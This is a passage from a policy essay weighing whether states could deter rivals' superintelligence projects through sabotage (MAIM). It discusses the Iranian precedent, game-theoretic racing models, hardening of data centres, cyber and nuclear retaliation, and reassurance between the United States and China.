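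Now suppose that each maiming attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project for good. If the saboteur gets only one attempt, the project has a 40% chance of surviving, which is far too high to deter the rival. Two independent attempts reduce that chance to 16%, three to 6.4% and four to 2.6%. On these figures, a state that could credibly threaten three attempts would deter its rival.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a victim learns from each one. If the success rate falls from 60% to 40%, 20% and then 10%, the project has a 17% chance of surviving all four attempts, which makes racing worthwhile again. In the worst case for the saboteur, a project is vulnerable either to every method or to none, so its chance of surviving four attempts is the same 40% as its chance of surviving one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether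 repeated sabotage is viable, since each side would strengthen its defences as the other used up its methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a leading project could use large numbers of AIs to fix its own security flaws. If that ruled out cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a rival's only remaining option would be a missile strike.

Time also limits the number of sabotage attempts. If each attempt takes three months to prepare, a saboteur could make four during a recursion that lasts a year, but only one if it lasts three months. Hendrycks and Khoja write that in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Some critics think it could take days or weeks, in which case even the first attempt might come too late.

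In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that sabotage would delay a rival's AI project but doubts that it would stop one. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a version saved before the damage. Their hardware varies in type, location and operator, so if an attack spread through it, someone would probably switch off the power. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Even missile strikes had not halted AI development in any game he had seen, though he stresses that the sample is small.

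Repeated sabotage could still delay a rival's project by years without ever stopping it, provided that the attacker keeps access. If a project needs 24 months of work, and an attack every six months has a 60% chance of wiping out that half-year's progress, the project takes five years on average instead of two. If the attacker loses access after two attempts, the average delay is only about seven months.

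Abecassis thinks the threat of mere delay is too weak to deter a state seeking world dominance, although risk-averse leaders might give up anyway. A deterring state would be tempted to strengthen its threat by adding targets outside AI. That is deterrence by punishment, the part of MAIM that most resembles nuclear retaliation and is most likely to lead to a wider war. The state would still have to carry out the punishment before its rival could stop it.

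### The Iranian precedent

Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as a comparison, has faced most of the steps on the escalation ladder. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In June 2025, a 12-day bombing campaign by Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

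The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 12 June 2025. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was targeted in the attacks. *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (The National, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has kept inspectors out of every bombed site since the attacks, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

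Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can say with much confidence how many months the bombing delayed its nuclear program. The attackers evidently did not consider the matter settled, because by August 2026 they were five months into a further campaign, which began about nine months after the first. Iran might still have had enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

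Iran's case supports the prediction that states will sabotage a programme they fear, and will do so more than once. It is poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters, because Iran kept enriching uranium until it was bombed. It also shows that an attack can leave the attacker unable to monitor the target, which it would need to do to attack again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would risk nuclear retaliation, a risk neither attacker faced in Iran.

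### Acting on a blurred picture

AI projects are harder to watch than uranium enrichment plants. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would count chips, computing power and data centres but miss better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread over many laboratories. Better spying would help, but a government that can spy well enough to monitor a rival's project can also steal from it, and the rival may respond to that threat.

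Errors in either direction could be disastrous. A government might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or might do nothing while the rival pulled ahead. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack as it nears superintelligence and so considers attacking first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had already warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

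A secure nuclear force lets a government wait until it is sure before it acts, but a threat of sabotage loses value the longer the government waits for better evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs push states towards early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this. They argue that MAIM would reduce the danger through inspections, talks about red lines and small warning attacks before large ones. They are right that governments would have a motive for sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But Abecassis points out that the plan for getting inspections is circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to obtain access, yet it needs that access to know when the threat should apply. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states against protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation,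 which keeps the projects exposed to the hasty attacks that critics fear.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. Governments would then have less to fear but no obvious point at which to act. A sudden leap would give them a strong motive to act but very little time to do it. MAIM works best if an AI project improves its own systems fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to interrupt it.

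### Delaney's odds

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates how likely the prediction is to hold, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

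Raising each estimate by ten percentage points increases the product from 25% to 39%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 15%. The original estimates also imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome critics of MAIM fear most. Delaney's second step counts only delays caused by actual attacks, so the 25% may leave out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat alone is enough.

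### Has automated AI research drawn a response?

The red line is full automation of AI research, so the growing use of AI in that research is an early test of whether governments are watching for a crossing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the first stages of a self-reinforcing process may already be visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. They also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

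No government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's project over the automation of research. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. The minister did not link these risks to the automation of research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the United States' lack of a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as a significant gap, and suggests responding to such acts with measures such as sanctions. If the United States followed this advice, it would be trying to deter maiming attacks, which is hard to reconcile with accepting them as necessary for stability.

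The lack of any announced sabotage is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a government would not announce a covert operation. Today's AI research also isn't fully autonomous, so nobody has crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. But the share of the work that AIs do can rise a little with every new model, a problem that Abecassis compares to salami slicing. A government that has tolerated each earlier increase will struggle to convince its rival that it would go to war over the next one.

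## Could anything else supply the missing retaliation?

If no state can punish a rival for reaching superintelligence, the main reason left to hold back is the danger that advanced AI poses to everyone. Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this danger, however great, would not slow a race already under way.

Tan models two states that are each deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task humans can, before they know whether it is safe. The AI has a probability π of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth V to the state that deployed it and almost nothing to the other. If it is not, both states suffer damage D. Building it costs I. Treating "almost nothing" as zero:

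- deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out, so a state does better by deploying whenever πV is greater than I. But in a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps the peace and has a value of 0. A first strike is better than waiting only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. A state therefore needs more to gain from striking first when the war would do more damage.

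Suppose I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is one half. A nuclear first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 1,020, or above 2,020 if the damage doubled. In the AI race, any prize above 20 is enough to justify deploying first, at either level of damage. With a prize of 100, deploying first has an expected value of −460 and letting the rival deploy has one of −500, so both states race even though each expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes between 20 and 1,020 the "suicide region".

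Confidence in its own safety work gives a state more reason to deploy first. If a state thinks its AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has 45%, letting the rival go first is worth −550 to it. Deploying even a worthless AI is worth −510, so the state would do that to stop the rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one.

### What if the rival might also wait?

A nuclear war would also be a shared catastrophe, but in Tan's race a state that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway. Adding one term to the model shows how much this expectation matters. If q is the chance that the rival deploys when the state holds back, deploying is worthwhile only if πV is greater than I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

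| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed to make deploying worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% (Tan's race) | 20 |
| 90% | 120 |
| 50% | 520 |
| 0% (the nuclear case) | 1,020 |

Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states choose between racing and developing AI safely. If the advantage of coming first outweighs the risk, each state races no matter what the other does. If the risk outweighs the advantage, each prefers to develop AI safely as long as the other does too, so mutual restraint can last. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes states already in one.

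Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing makes states keener to race, but the danger cancels out even without it. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the prize needed would rise only from 20 to 40, and D would still make no difference. By Tan's formula, states would wait until deployment was worth the risk to both of them only if the loser received at least about 49.5% of the prize.

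The size of the winner's advantage matters more in the RAND model, because a smaller advantage makes restraint stable at lower levels of danger. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a large AI lead would not let a state safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. That is a reason to expect a smaller advantage, since a country that came second would lose less than Tan supposes. The rival may also not always race. Mueller suggests in the same volume that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology afterwards.

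Neither point helps if governments do not believe it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which participants, advising an imaginary US president, learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Their beliefs about the advantage of coming first affected how much they were willing to risk. Tan's model fits two governments that are each certain the other will not stop. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race, which suggests that the two governments have not reached that certainty.

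Tan proposes a cost that falls only on whoever deploys, because such a cost does not cancel out. Developers would pay a large deposit and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the damage that each player would suffer, and Tan accepts that nobody could afford this if the damage were global ruin. The scheme would also need an authority able to collect from Washington and Beijing.

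A credible threat of retaliation would be another deterrent of this kind. It might come from AI projects that survive attack, from cyberattacks held in reserve, or from existing nuclear forces. A state might want to retaliate against an attack on its own AI project or against a rival's successful bid for dominance, and the same threat may not deter both.

### AI projects that can survive an attack

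In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired their strategy. It aims to avoid disaster however the AI race unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it.

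Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch its rivals closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing, duplicating and hardening it.

Dispersed computing and backed-up models could survive an attack, which is the first requirement for a second strike. They do not meet the second requirement, the ability to harm the attacker in return, because a restored data centre only goes back to training models. Mueller therefore treats hardening and redundancy as deterrence by denial.

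Denial works badly against cheap attacks. If a successful cyberattack is worth 100 to the attacker and costs 1 to attempt, a defence that stops 95% of attempts still leaves the attacker with an average net gain of 4 per attempt. Mueller adds that the defender pays most of the cost in advance, and that the attacker can choose among the weak points that remain.

Mazarr says he wants an analogue of guaranteed retaliation "across a wide range of tools", but he does not say which tools a country would use to retaliate. AI that survived an attack could run cyberattacks or help to design weapons. That might punish a rival for destroying a data centre, but it would do much less against a rival that already had superintelligence, unless the gap between the two countries' AI was as small as Mazarr expects.

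### Cyberattacks held in reserve

A state could instead gain hidden access to its rival's power grid, banks or military networks and threaten to use it. Destroying the state's data centres would not remove this access. The threat would also be easier to believe than a nuclear one, because carrying it out would be less likely to destroy both countries.

As with sabotage, the threat deters only if the opponent knows about it, but revealing it shows the opponent what to repair. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explained this problem for cyberattacks on nuclear command systems in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that states have more reason to disclose a secret capability when the rival would struggle to counter it, or when they have others to replace it. A state can reveal that it has missile submarines because a rival still cannot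 find them, but a rival that learns of a flaw in a particular network can usually repair it.

AI might loosen this constraint. If a state's AI can find new flaws on demand, the state can advertise that ability while keeping each flaw secret. Published tests of AI hacking already provide some evidence of this ability. But defenders can also use it to find and repair flaws, and a rival with superintelligence would presumably be the best at doing so.

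Suppose a state has ten separate ways into its rival's networks, and the rival has a 10% chance of discovering each one in any month. On average, about three will remain after a year. If better AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, there is an 87% chance that none will remain. A reserve of cyberattacks is therefore least dependable against a rival that already has the lead in AI.

Retaliating for sabotage also requires knowing who did it. Mueller points out that an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment, though attacks small enough to hide may achieve less.

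### Nuclear threats over a damaged data centre

The United States, Russia and China have publicly known nuclear forces that can probably survive an attack and can certainly retaliate. It is much less certain that anyone would believe a threat to use them over a damaged data centre.

A milder threat to destroy the attacker's own data centres might not be enough. A state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its AI industry to cripple the leader's, so Mueller thinks the punishment would have to be worse than the original damage. But the threat becomes less credible as the punishment exceeds the damage by more.

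Nuclear weapons are destructive enough to make up for some of this doubt. If an attacker would gain 100 from crippling a rival's AI industry and lose 100,000 from nuclear retaliation, any chance of retaliation above 0.1% should deter it. A missile campaign large enough to cripple American AI might well carry that much risk. Mueller is sure that smaller or more ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, although neither side can know in advance exactly where the threshold for retaliation lies.

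Some ways of making the threat more believable conflict with MAIM, because a threat that protected an AI project from sabotage would also protect a bid for dominance. Mueller mentions placing likely targets near civilian populations so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres far from cities. Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility of the United States committing in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article calls such threats "effective hardening" and thinks they are plausible but destabilising.

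If a rival had built superintelligence but had not yet attacked anyone, punishing it with nuclear weapons would mean starting a nuclear war. The threat of nuclear retaliation becomes believable once the rival tries to conquer a state or overthrow its government, because that state then has little left to lose. Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states could resist coercion over vital interests in this way. As long as their weapons survive, these states may be able to deter a rival from using superintelligence for conquest, but not from building it.

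### Should states protect their AI projects?

Both sides in the argument over hardening cite Cold War precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues consider burying data centres impractical and suggest that states reach understandings not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. The RAND researchers want to protect AI projects, as the superpowers protected their missiles.

Protecting missiles from attack makes both sides safer if their owner will fire them only in retaliation, but protecting a weapon that could disarm the enemy makes both sides less safe, because the enemy loses its last chance to stop it. Whether protecting an AI project is wise therefore depends on which kind of weapon the project more closely resembles.

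Much of the dispute over hardening AI projects is about how much power superintelligence would confer, and how suddenly. MAIM is based on the assumption that sole control of superintelligence brings dominance. If that is right, an AI project is more like a first-strike weapon, and hardening it helps its owner finish building superintelligence. Mazarr expects AI to advance unevenly, with no single step bringing dominance. In that case, the project is closer to an ordinary industry, and leaving it exposed invites attacks for no benefit. An AI project becomes part of a retaliatory force only if the state relies on it to strike back.

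The same data centre could serve ordinary customers one month and run an intelligence recursion the next. Vaynman and Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspectors would need access to other military and economic secrets to distinguish military from civilian AI. They propose that leading states and companies agree on distinguishing marks for military systems, such as separate hardware. If states could also mark the sites capable of recursion, they could leave those sites exposed and protect the rest. Backups would still be a problem because a saved model that lets a hospital restore its services could also let a dangerous project resume.

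Governments may have less choice than the argument implies. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks it would be hard to make American AI vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and is mostly privately owned. The commenter who defends MAIM replies that there are few frontier data centres and that their security is terrible.

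The commenter also suggests that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data centre a rival tried to build. Such a threat could make construction itself a cause of war. A government that expected a project to be out of reach in two years would have a reason to attack it now.

### What promises and talks can do

Reassurance could make retaliation less necessary, even though it punishes nobody, by persuading each side that the other might hold back. In the example above, if one side's estimate of the chance that its rival will deploy anyway falls from 90% to 50%, the prize needed to justify deploying rises from 120 to 520.

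In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far more powerful. Leaders can also change their minds or lose office, so even a sincere promise may not last. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being overpowered. If war would do the rival 30 units of harm and being overpowered would do it 100, the rival will tolerate a risk of up to 30%.

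Reassurance therefore does not have to be complete. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that superintelligence can bring dominance, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States will get there first, and a 60% chance that it would then abuse its power. The combined risk is 15%, half the level at which war becomes attractive. Nuclear weapons help too, because the rival will tolerate more risk if war would do it more damage.

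Patell and Guest also consider stronger commitments, such as placing assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, or building AI that refuses to help overpower other countries. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to be sure there were no secret systems.

Contacts between the United States and China, such as those of autumn 2026, can help each government judge what the other intends and whether it is considering a preventive attack. They also let the two governments negotiate commitments that would harm whichever one broke them. Private assurances are less credible, because a government planning to dominate its rivals would offer the same ones.

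Talks might eventually produce monitoring as well, but Tan expects the effect of monitoring to change as the race goes on. While both sides are far from AGI, reliable monitoring would let them slow down and work on safety. Near the end, the trailing side could learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, which could push it to deploy an unsafe system first.
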